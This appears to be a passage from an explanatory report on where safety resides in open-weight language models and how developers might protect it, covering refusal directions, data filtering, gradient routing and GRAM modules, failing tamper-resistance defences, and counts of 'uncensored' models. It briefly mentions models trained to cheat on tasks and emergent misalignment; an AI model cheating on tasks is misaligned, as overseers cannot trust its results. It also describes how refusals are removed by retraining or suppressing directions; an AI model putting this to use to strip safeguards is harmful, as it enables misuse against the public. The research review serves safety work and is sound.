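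The MLP weights make up most of a model like this, so the result only slightly narrows down where safety is located. They also carried over unwanted behaviour. Of 100 harmless requests that the safer model wrongly refused, the altered model also wrongly refused 33.

The researchers then divided the MLP weights into seven groups of four layers. Copying the most effective group, near the middle of the network, produced 13 refusals of the harmful requests. Copying the best six groups produced 64, but adding the seventh reduced this to 61. In a second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1, no single group produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. Refusal seems to be stronger in some layers than in others, but it depends on how the layers work together.

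*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews attempts to use this concentration to make models safer in languages with little training data. One group edited a small subset of weights, another transplanted whole layers, and a third adjusted the attention components most responsible for harmful answers. Such different changes can all improve safety, which suggests that safety depends on several parts of a model.

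### Mixture-of-experts models

The mixture-of-experts design of some open-weight models might make safety easier to detach. In these models, each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If a handful of experts produced all the refusals, someone could disable those and leave the rest unchanged.

*SAFEx* (2025) introduced a statistical method for finding the experts that matter most for safety. The method repeatedly samples requests and identifies experts that are consistently active, which reduces the risk of selecting one by chance.

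*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) used a related idea to decide which experts should receive safety training. Selecting about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer gave the best balance. Selecting fewer left the models less safe, while selecting many more harmed their general performance and made them refuse more harmless requests. The best number differed between the two models tested. The useful experts were therefore a minority, but there were many more of them than a few specialised safety units.

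### More than one direction

Later work has also complicated the finding that refusal follows a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, from rejecting hate speech to explaining that a question was incomplete, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

Each kind of refusal had its own direction. The cosine similarity between directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

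Yet strengthening almost any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. One direction produced short expressions of confusion, for example, and another produced moral criticism. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of internal features that the different kinds of refusal share, along with more specialised features that affect style.

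*Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Refusal is therefore more complicated than the 2024 result suggested, but not much harder to disable, since several of these directions can each turn it on or off.

### The search for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether a model's weights have a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) that affects safety and little else. If one existed, a firm could fine-tune the model freely and then filter out any change that affected safety.

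Researchers studied five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. For each one, they calculated the change made by safety training by subtracting the base model's weights from those of its aligned version. They divided this change into directions, ranked them by how much of the change each accounted for, and treated the highest-ranked directions as a candidate safety subspace. Because safety training also teaches models to follow instructions, they repeated the analysis on models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

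They then fine-tuned the models again and used projection to find how much of the new change lay inside the candidate subspace. Suppose a change consists of two numbers, 3 and 4, and the subspace covers only the first. Projection keeps the 3 and discards the 4. The energy-kept ratio compares the squared size of what remains with the squared size of the whole change:

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖² = 3² / (3² + 4²) = 9/25 = 36%

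Here Δ (delta) is the whole change and PΔ is the part that projection keeps.

In their first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. A subspace specific to safety should have contained more of the change from training on harmful answers than of the change from training on mathematics. But the energy-kept ratio was about the same for both, and about the same as for random directions. It rose in step with the number of directions they kept.

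But the top-ranked directions had a stronger effect on behaviour. The table gives the results for the aligned models when the researchers kept half the directions. Accuracy is the share of school mathematics problems the model solved after the mathematical training. Harmfulness is an AI judge's average score, from 1 to 5, after the harmful training.

| Model | Accuracy, top directions | Accuracy, random directions | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
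|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 55% | 53% | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 65% | 64% | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 76% | 75% | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 25% | 22% | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26% | 25% | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The same directions made the models better at mathematics or more harmful, depending on what the researchers trained them to do. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are useful for learning in general and are not specific to safety.

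The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. The top directions clearly affect other abilities, but they may also have some special connection with safety. In Llama-2 7B, the top directions gave about 52% of the increase in harmfulness that full fine-tuning caused, compared with 25% for random directions. For the improvement in mathematics, the figures were closer, at about 60% and 50%. The gains in accuracy are only 1 to 3 percentage points.

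In a second experiment, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics training and tried to filter out their effect. The mixture raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5 1.5B from 47% to 60%, but also its harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16. As the researchers removed more of the change that lay in the candidate subspace, both figures fell together, so they could not remove the harm while keeping the gain in accuracy.

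They also compared the weight changes from different kinds of training with each other, in case the candidate subspace was the wrong one. Safety training and harmful training push a model's behaviour in opposite directions, so if safety had its own region of the weights, both should alter that region. But these two kinds of training never produced the most similar pair of changes in any layer of any model. In the aligned models, the changes from harmful training were more like those from mathematics training than those from safety training. This may be partly because harmful and mathematics training were both short rounds of fine-tuning that started from the same model.

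A final experiment compared the models' activations on 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 requests from each of two harmful collections. The main patterns of activation overlapped heavily, and those for the two harmful collections were sometimes less similar to each other than to those for the mathematics problems.

Ponkshe and colleagues checked some of these results with another safety-training method and by examining individual layers, and reached the same conclusion. But they tested only linear subspaces, so safety might still be distinct in some more complicated way.

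### Recognising harm and refusing to help

"Safety" can refer to several abilities. A model may contain information about whether a request is harmful, and it may also tend to refuse harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers gave models harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

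*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, counts the answer "No" as a refusal word. A reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly make a model more likely to produce words of refusal, whatever those words mean in context. Refusal would then be even more superficial than the original result suggested.

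When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. They used that signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A modified model may therefore still contain the information it would need to refuse.

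Other researchers have since found a similar separation. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a mixture-of-experts model that works in English and several Indian languages. Information about harm became readable in the middle layers, but the largest changes linked to refusal came later and in almost unrelated directions. This helps explain how the model could detect harm in all these languages but refuse less reliably in some.

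The separation also matters when models operate other software. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared requests made in conversation with requests to act through software tools. The models refused harmful tool requests less often, but a detector based on the conversations could still identify them, with an AUC between 0.758 and 0.913.

These findings are compatible with the overlapping activations found by Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared the broad patterns that account for most of the activity in a layer. Two sets of requests can produce very similar patterns overall and still differ reliably along one direction among thousands.

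### Dangerous knowledge

A model that has stopped refusing can do harm only if it can produce harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for the weights that make this possible. They scored each weight by how much it helped the model write harmful answers, excluded those that were also important for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

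Changing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) greatly reduced harmful answers. The change worked even in models whose refusals the researchers had disabled. These models then often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer. Weights they had found by studying one kind of harm, such as malware, also affected other kinds, such as hate speech.

The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why those requests were dangerous. Their performance on most ordinary tests changed little, although they followed instructions less well and refused harmless questions about money more often.

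This seems to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues because the two groups were looking for different things. Orgad and colleagues searched weight by weight for a small set that the model needs to produce harmful answers, and excluded weights with other important uses. They do not regard this set as the whole mechanism. A model with only those weights would not work at all.

The separation was much clearer in safety-trained models than in their base models. In OLMo-3, whose developer has published versions from different stages of training, the separation became independent of refusal only after the model had learned from examples of better and worse answers. Safety training can therefore do more than add refusals, so a modifier who disables the refusals does not necessarily restore the model as it was before that training.

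Zeroing the weights seems to leave most of the underlying knowledge intact. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability to write harmful answers, although some of the new answers had the right form but no useful content. Orgad and colleagues also tried their method on ordinary factual knowledge but could not separate it from the model's other abilities.

Refusal training therefore leaves much of a model's knowledge in place. Some researchers are trying to gather dangerous knowledge in a removable module, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one.

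### Broader judgement

People might also hope that a model that refuses to help with a crime has some wider grasp of right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusals with moral judgement, meaning a model's ability to classify behaviour as acceptable or not.

In OLMo-3, the internal patterns linked to moral content formed during training on general text, before any safety training. Safety training altered them once and then left them largely unchanged. The direction for refusal, by contrast, was mostly new, with a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model.

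To see what influenced refusals in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one about stealing an employer's money and one about managing it honestly, and swapped part of the model's activations between the two requests in each pair. As more of the moral content was swapped, the effect on the signal for moral judgement grew to 66% of the effect of a full swap, while the effect on the refusal signal levelled off at about 24%. Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm and only a little on the model's wider moral knowledge.

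When Reblitz-Richardson suppressed refusals in OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but accuracy on moral judgements stayed at about 75%. In Llama-3.1, suppressing refusals reduced that accuracy from 75% to about 60%, while random changes of the same kind left it near 75%. Refusals in Llama-3.1 also seemed to draw on much more of the model's moral content than those in OLMo-3. Safety that can be removed from one model without harming its other abilities may therefore be tied to such abilities in another.

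This evidence is limited. OLMo-3 refuses few harmful requests to begin with, and with only 42 pairs, the difference between the effects on judgement and refusal was not statistically clear. Reblitz-Richardson also tested a Qwen model, but the results were inconclusive. In a third model, OpenAI's mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b, refusals seemed to follow harm in the same way as in OLMo-3, but the evidence was only a correlation.

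A developer that makes a model refuse reliably has not secured everything people mean by safety, because the model's wider behaviour can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with refusals. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as poor medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Orgad and colleagues found a small set of weights that contributed to this. Zeroing those weights before the narrow training reduced emergent misalignment, but zeroing the weights for harmful answers did not.

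### Removable without being separable

To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model must detect the harm, pass that information to the layers that shape the reply, and begin the reply with a refusal. If each step works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole process works about 97% of the time. If someone completely disables one step, the process fails, however reliable the other steps are.

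A safeguard can therefore be removable even if it can't be separated from the rest of the model. Someone who wants to stop refusals has to find only one point of failure. Extracting safety, or protecting it completely during fine-tuning, is harder because it would require finding everything safety depends on and separating that from the model's other abilities. The experiments on single directions concern the first task, and those of Ponkshe and colleagues concern the second.

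Ponkshe and colleagues accept this distinction. They write that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in one version of a model, but that this does not show that a stable subspace containing only safety exists.

Their method could also miss a small but decisive part, because it concentrates on the directions that account for most of a change. Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal direction among those along which OLMo-3's activations varied least, and a search for the largest patterns might easily overlook such a direction.

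The difference between the two tasks also explains why repairs are possible. Adapters such as SafeGene can restore some refusals without containing everything that makes a model safe. But a repair is likely to have side effects if it changes parts of the model that have other functions. For example, the transplanted MLP weights made a model refuse harmless requests.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models are many times bigger. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful generation became easier to separate from useful abilities as models grew. Larger models might therefore be more modular than the ones Ponkshe and colleagues studied, but refusal, knowledge and judgement may not all change in the same way.

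### Whether the developer shipped an optional part

When a developer publishes an open-weight model, it is fair to describe a separate guard model as an optional extra, but not refusal training, since B had to alter Firm A's chatbot model to stop it refusing.

A could not defend a risky release by arguing that safety was entangled with the rest of the model. If people can easily disable refusals, it makes little practical difference that the refusals are not a separate file they can delete. The refusals may be easy to remove because of the way developers normally train models, rather than because A designed them to be removable. In that case, A's share of the blame depends partly on whether a more durable method was available.

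The Llama-3.1 result shows that other behaviour can change along with the refusals, so the altered model may not simply be A's model without the refusals, as B might describe it. The firm that fine-tunes a model on medical notes cannot keep it safe just by leaving a known safety part alone, because useful training can affect the same directions.

For developers, the most important finding is that a model's knowledge, and often its ability to recognise harm, can remain largely intact after its refusals are removed. This supports the recommendation by Z.AI and Concordia AI that developers judge a model by what it could do after modification.

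## Can dangerous knowledge be left out, or safeguards made to last?

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, but a developer could remove that knowledge before publishing the weights. B could then disable every refusal in Firm A's model and still get little help with, say, weapons-related virology, because the model would contain little knowledge of it.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or have the model store that knowledge in a part they later delete. Other researchers leave the knowledge in place and try to make the model's refusals harder to undo. So far, filtering has held up best, and lasting refusals have been very hard to build.

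### Filtering the training data

Testing a filter properly means training models from scratch, which few public research groups can afford. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, did the work with the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University. The filter targeted fairly harmless biology that overlaps with research on biological weapons, so the team did not have to handle real weapons information.

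Their filter starts with a list of terms that a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier can then identify the hazardous documents among the rest. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The researchers used the classifier only in the last phase of training. Their strictest version didn't use it and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the main training set.

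O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but they found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version that never shows the model the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

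The researchers then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights). Safeguards added after training had lasted less than a tenth as long. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly weakened one of those safeguards, but it restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models, which is useful for firms that fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

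Filtering probably lasts longer because an attacker has to teach the model the missing facts, which takes more training than undoing refusals. Still, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues think such retraining might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right text may be harder. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuine weapons information would be more difficult to collect, but nobody knows how much of that information an attacker would need.

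### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested filtered and unfiltered models on them, with and without a research summary that contained the answer. Both kinds of model answered well when they had the summary. Many models can now search the web, so the information need not come from the user.

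O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is true of a single easy question, but a novice planning something complicated might need help choosing among hundreds of papers and understanding them. A filtered model might or might not be good at that. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

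Another safeguard, circuit breaking, partly fills this gap by training a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Models with circuit breaking had trouble using the summaries, and those with both safeguards did best across the tests. But no combination of safeguards held up when retraining and supplied information were used together.

Filtering also works better for removing facts than for removing harmful tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, while a model can be abusive or attempt a harmful request without rare facts. If they are right, filtering can supplement refusal training but not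 replace it.

Filtering may not suit every kind of knowledge either. Casper and colleagues report good results for whole fields of science but poor ones for some narrow topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills, the skills that made the release of GLM-5.3 worrying, without harming defensive ones.

At least one large developer's attempt to leave out dangerous knowledge seems to have failed. OpenAI filtered the training data for its gpt-oss models, paying particular attention to hazardous biology, according to the model card quoted in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025). Casper and colleagues report that researchers found the filtering ineffective in worst-case tests of gpt-oss. The reason is hard to determine because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. Stella Biderman,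 EleutherAI's director, told Goldman that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about this, partly because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer also publishes tests of the finished model.

A filter can remove harmless documents as well as miss hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so the model lost more harmless documents than hazardous ones. A more lenient filter would keep more useful science but also let more dangerous material through.

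### Gradient routing

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is less affected by such mistakes. During training, a list of numbers called the gradient determines how far each weight changes and in which direction. Ordinarily any weight may change, but with gradient routing the developer reserves some weights for hazardous subjects and blocks changes to the others when the text is hazardous. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

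Shilov and colleagues used a refined version to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of performance on other subjects, it removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, but the model needed about 6% more computation to learn general knowledge.

They also measured how much biology text the model needed to relearn the subject. After gradient routing, it needed 92 million tokens to predict such text as well as an ordinary model. After unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, it needed only 13 million, about a seventh as many. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million tokens, so gradient routing and strict filtering were equally durable.

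### How GRAM works

In July 2026 the research company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A developer could use it to give a vetted laboratory a model that knows virology and give everyone else the same model without that knowledge. Anthropic now makes a similar distinction between Mythos and Fable with classifiers, which leave the model's knowledge unchanged.

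Before training begins, the developer adds several small modules to the MLP in each layer, one for each sensitive subject. The original MLP, with the rest of the network, forms the core. For an input *x*, the layer adds up whatever is switched on:

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ · virology(*x*) + *m*₂ · cybersecurity(*x*) + …

Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

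Every batch of training text is labeled by subject. When the text is general, the core learns from it, and the program occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without modules. When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict the next token together, while the other modules stay off. The module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only part of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mainly in its own module, which can rely on the core for grammar and general science.

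After training, the developer deletes the modules that a particular group of users should not have. No further training is necessary.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account of the method, in which the core is frozen whenever the model trains on virology text. In the main experiment, the core was frozen only about half the time. This was deliberate, because sensitive text also contains useful general knowledge, but it let some virology reach the core.

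### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. Each ratio compares a tested model with a baseline, which is an ordinary model trained on all the data. The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The compute ratio is the number of training steps the baseline took to reach the tested model's loss, divided by the number it took to reach its own final loss.

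Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 3.16 at step 6,000 and 3.00 at the end. If a model without its virology module also has a loss of 3.16, its compute ratio is 6,000 / 10,000, or 0.60.

A score of 0.60 does not mean that the knowledge is absent, or that 40% of it has gone. Models learn quickly at first and slowly later, so the baseline may already have learned most of what it will ever know about virology after 60% of its training. Roland and colleagues describe the baseline's progress with a curve of the form

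*L*(*s*) = *A* · (*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

where *L* is the loss after *s* steps and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. If α is 0.1 and *s*₀ is zero, the loss after 60% of training is 0.6^(−0.1), or about 1.05 times the final loss. The model in the example predicts virology text only about 5% worse than the baseline by this measure.

A model that had never read a virology paper could still predict much of one from its knowledge of English and ordinary biology, so even a perfect method would not score zero. The score of a model trained on filtered data is a fairer standard than zero.

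### What the experiments found

The first test used two million short children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers trained a model with 26 million weights and gave four topics their own modules. Given the start of a story about a strange whirring noise outside a boy's house, the baseline described a spaceship and a green alien, while GRAM without its alien module wrote about tiny robots in the fields.

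The table compares the compute ratios. High scores are better for general stories and kept topics, and low scores are better for removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

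GRAM nearly matched filtering on every measure, using one model instead of five. Unlearning seemed to work tolerably well before retraining, but retraining restored almost all the knowledge it was meant to remove.

These results depend partly on how often the core learns from the special topics. Scores were 0.69 on the removed topics and 0.90 on general stories when the core never learned from the special topics, and 0.89 and 0.97 when it always did. A developer has to give up some general performance to isolate a subject more completely.

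The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights. Their training data included 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up only 0.25% of the data. Lisp, which is harmless, stood in for specialised code that a company might want to keep private.

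Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and the model's general performance stayed close to the baseline's. To see whether the knowledge would return, the researchers retrained each model on about half a million tokens from the missing subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while unlearning again failed.

The recovery test was mild. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in theirs, although their models were larger. Roland and colleagues describe their imagined attacker as limited, and they expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

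They then trained seven sizes of model, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further its score on a removed subject fell below the baseline's, and the less it regained through retraining. Filtering showed the same pattern. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models use most of their capacity for the basics of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones also learn details that appear only in specialist papers. The researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM also did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which they attribute to a change in their training procedure.

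The compute ratio could fall even as models become more able to help with dangerous work, because the scores compare each model with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines know much more. Roland and colleagues acknowledge on Anthropic's alignment blog that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Someone deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what it can actually do.

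### Ordinary adapters and missing labels

LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in the test on a model with 800 million weights. The researchers trained a core model on general data alone, froze it, and trained one adapter for each sensitive subject. Leaving out an adapter then had much the same effect as deleting a GRAM module. In a smaller experiment, the way they trained the removable part mattered more than whether it was an adapter or a set of extra neurons, which made little difference.

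A developer could therefore get most of the benefit with adapters, a familiar tool, at least when the sensitive data is a small part of the whole and every document is labeled correctly. Roland and colleagues note that their experiment suited adapters, which may not be able to store everything in a larger body of specialist text.

GRAM worked better than adapters when several subjects were on at once. With all four modules active, the model predicted virology papers as well as it did with the virology module alone. Adding four adapters together made the model worse at everything. Each of GRAM's four modules can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model.

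GRAM also removed knowledge more effectively when labels were incomplete. In this test, the researchers used models with 400 million weights and hid the labels of half the training data. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled text as general, and so trained the core on hazardous papers. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained them all. After the researchers deleted all the modules, the GRAM model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

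Roland and colleagues think this happens because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs virology from unlabelled text. If so, GRAM could help with the mistakes that any real filter makes. But the labels in this test were missing at random, whereas a real classifier might repeatedly miss the same kind of document, such as papers that use unusual terms. Roland and colleagues leave that problem for future research. The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues is encouraging because gradient routing still did better than filtering when the labels came from a real classifier.

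A developer that only wants to publish one model without virology doesn't need 16 versions. Filtering is simpler in that case, and the main reason to consider GRAM is that it tolerates missing labels. The modules are more useful to a company that also wants to sell the full model to customers it trusts.

### What remains untested

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it is unsure whether it ever will. The largest test model had 5 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models. Using the method in a commercial training run would also take a lot of engineering work.

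The test models had learned only to continue text. A chatbot needs further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and nobody knows whether that training would keep the subjects separate or blend them again. Loss is also a poor measure of practical help. A model might predict virology papers badly and still give a useful answer about one step in a laboratory procedure.

Some dangerous knowledge may not be separable from harmless knowledge by any method. Virology depends on cell biology, and breaking into a computer system takes much the same understanding as defending it. If a developer leaves this shared knowledge in the core, a determined user may be able to work out some of what was in the module. If the developer moves it into the module, the public version becomes worse at ordinary biology or programming. Roland and colleagues point out that data filtering has the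 same problem.

GRAM is also unlikely to solve the problem of information in the prompt. A model without its virology module can still process a paper supplied in the prompt, and there is no obvious reason why it would use the paper less effectively than a filtered model does.

Later work suggests that gradient routing can isolate some unwanted behaviors as well as facts. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to already trained models with up to 32 billion weights and collected their tendency to cheat on tasks in a removable adapter.

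### Making refusals last

Developers who leave dangerous knowledge in a model depend on tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights. Inventors of protective training methods have often reported that their models withstand retraining on thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested such methods, the best lasted only several hundred retraining steps. The longer-lasting methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

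Testing in 2026 has mostly confirmed this. *TamperBench* (2026) compared 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, under nine kinds of tampering. The defences that developers can add before release largely failed.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Few Steps Further*. The developer has to finish its defence before release, while the attacker can study the published model and keep training for as long as necessary. They reviewed 15 defences and found that each prepares the model for only a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short period of retraining. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful answers. Others let it learn them but try to ruin its general abilities in the process, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

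They tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They put each combination through harmful retraining at three intensities, for 72 runs in total. Every run left the model more harmful than it was at release, and the StrongREJECT score rose by 0.37 on average. At the highest intensity, the defended versions of Llama-3.1 scored within 0.013 of the undefended one.

One of the defences kept harmfulness low throughout in the Zephyr model, but not in the other models. In several runs, the model lost general ability as it became more harmful. This counts as a partial success, because someone who wants help with a difficult crime needs a capable model.

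One newer method does better by preparing the model for a longer attack. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the developer simulates many steps of harmful retraining, records how the weights change, and trains the model to stay safe when that change is added to its weights. Simulating a long attack takes a lot of computation, so the method reuses each simulated attack many times.

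The researchers tried this mainly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. After retraining on one set of harmful examples, the attack success rate on a standard test was 18%, compared with 56% for a model with only ordinary safety training. With an earlier defence based on a similar idea, the rate was 91%, worse than with no special defence. With a different set of harmful examples, however, the new method lowered the rate only from 76% to 71%, and a developer can't know which examples an attacker will choose.

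The objection from Zloczower and colleagues applies here too. Somebody else can run a longer attack than any the developer simulates. Making retraining too expensive for most people would help only a little, since one skilled modifier can share the retrained model.

### The decision to ship a module

Suppose Firm A had trained its model with GRAM and then published it with the virology module included. Somebody at A would have decided to include the module, and a court or regulator could ask why. A would have known which data went into the module and could have tested the model with and without it, so it could not easily claim that the dangerous knowledge was an unavoidable part of a useful product.

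With ordinary training, A has a better excuse. Knowledge of virology spreads through the whole network along with everything else, and A can truthfully say that it trained the model not to misuse that knowledge. Filtering lets A leave the knowledge out, but A has to decide before training, through many small judgments about what counts as hazardous. If tests later show that the filter failed, A may have to retrain the model from scratch. With a module, A can decide after seeing the test results.

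Withholding the module would also shift more of the responsibility for any later harm from A to B. B could still undo the refusals, but would also have to find dangerous material and teach it to the model to restore the missing knowledge, which is hard to do by accident and hard to blame on A.

If A tried to satisfy everyone by publishing the core and sending the module only to vetted laboratories, a single leaked copy of the module could restore the missing ability for everyone with the core, and A could not recall it. The file could be small, since each module in the 800-million-weight experiment had about 49 million weights, which would fit in roughly 100 megabytes. It would be safer for A to keep the module on its own computers and offer vetted customers the full model as a hosted service.

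None of this would have protected D, because a health app needs ordinary information about painkillers.

The developer should also have to show that the deletion worked. A company could remove a module and announce that its model's virology knowledge is gone when much of it remains in the core. A regulator would want tests of the downloadable version, including tests after retraining and with research papers in the prompt.

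The standard of reasonable care will depend on which methods a developer could have used. Filtering out hazardous biology costs little, and the details of one workable method have been public since August 2025, so a developer that now trains a highly capable open-weight model on unfiltered virology papers should have a good reason. It would be unfair to criticise a developer for not using GRAM, which nobody has yet tried in a finished chatbot. A developer that relied on tamper-resistant refusals to justify releasing a dangerous model would have a weak case, because independent tests have repeatedly shown that such protection does not last.

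## How often safeguards are removed, and with what effect

Developers cannot yet stop people from removing a model's refusals once its weights are published. People have done this to thousands of models, and researchers can roughly measure the dangerous abilities it exposes. They know much less about how much harm has followed.

### Counting altered models

People who remove a model's safeguards often want others to find the altered model, so they put words such as "uncensored" in its name or description. Researchers count altered models by searching for these words. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 such models on Hugging Face by September 2025, posted by 1,303 accounts. These models were less than half a percent of the more than 2 million on the site.

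The AI security company 10a Labs ran a wider search, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 12,360 listings connected with the removal of safeguards, but only 3,471 of these were newly altered models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and the rest were blends of several models or collections of harmful training data. The total therefore overstates the number of altered models, since it counts many of them several times.

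Modifiers published about 89 newly altered models a month until a program that automates the work appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month after that. The work was already cheap. Sokhansanj cites a team that used 2024 technology to remove most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. It now takes little skill, too. A Financial Times investigation, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), found that free software could remove safeguards in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

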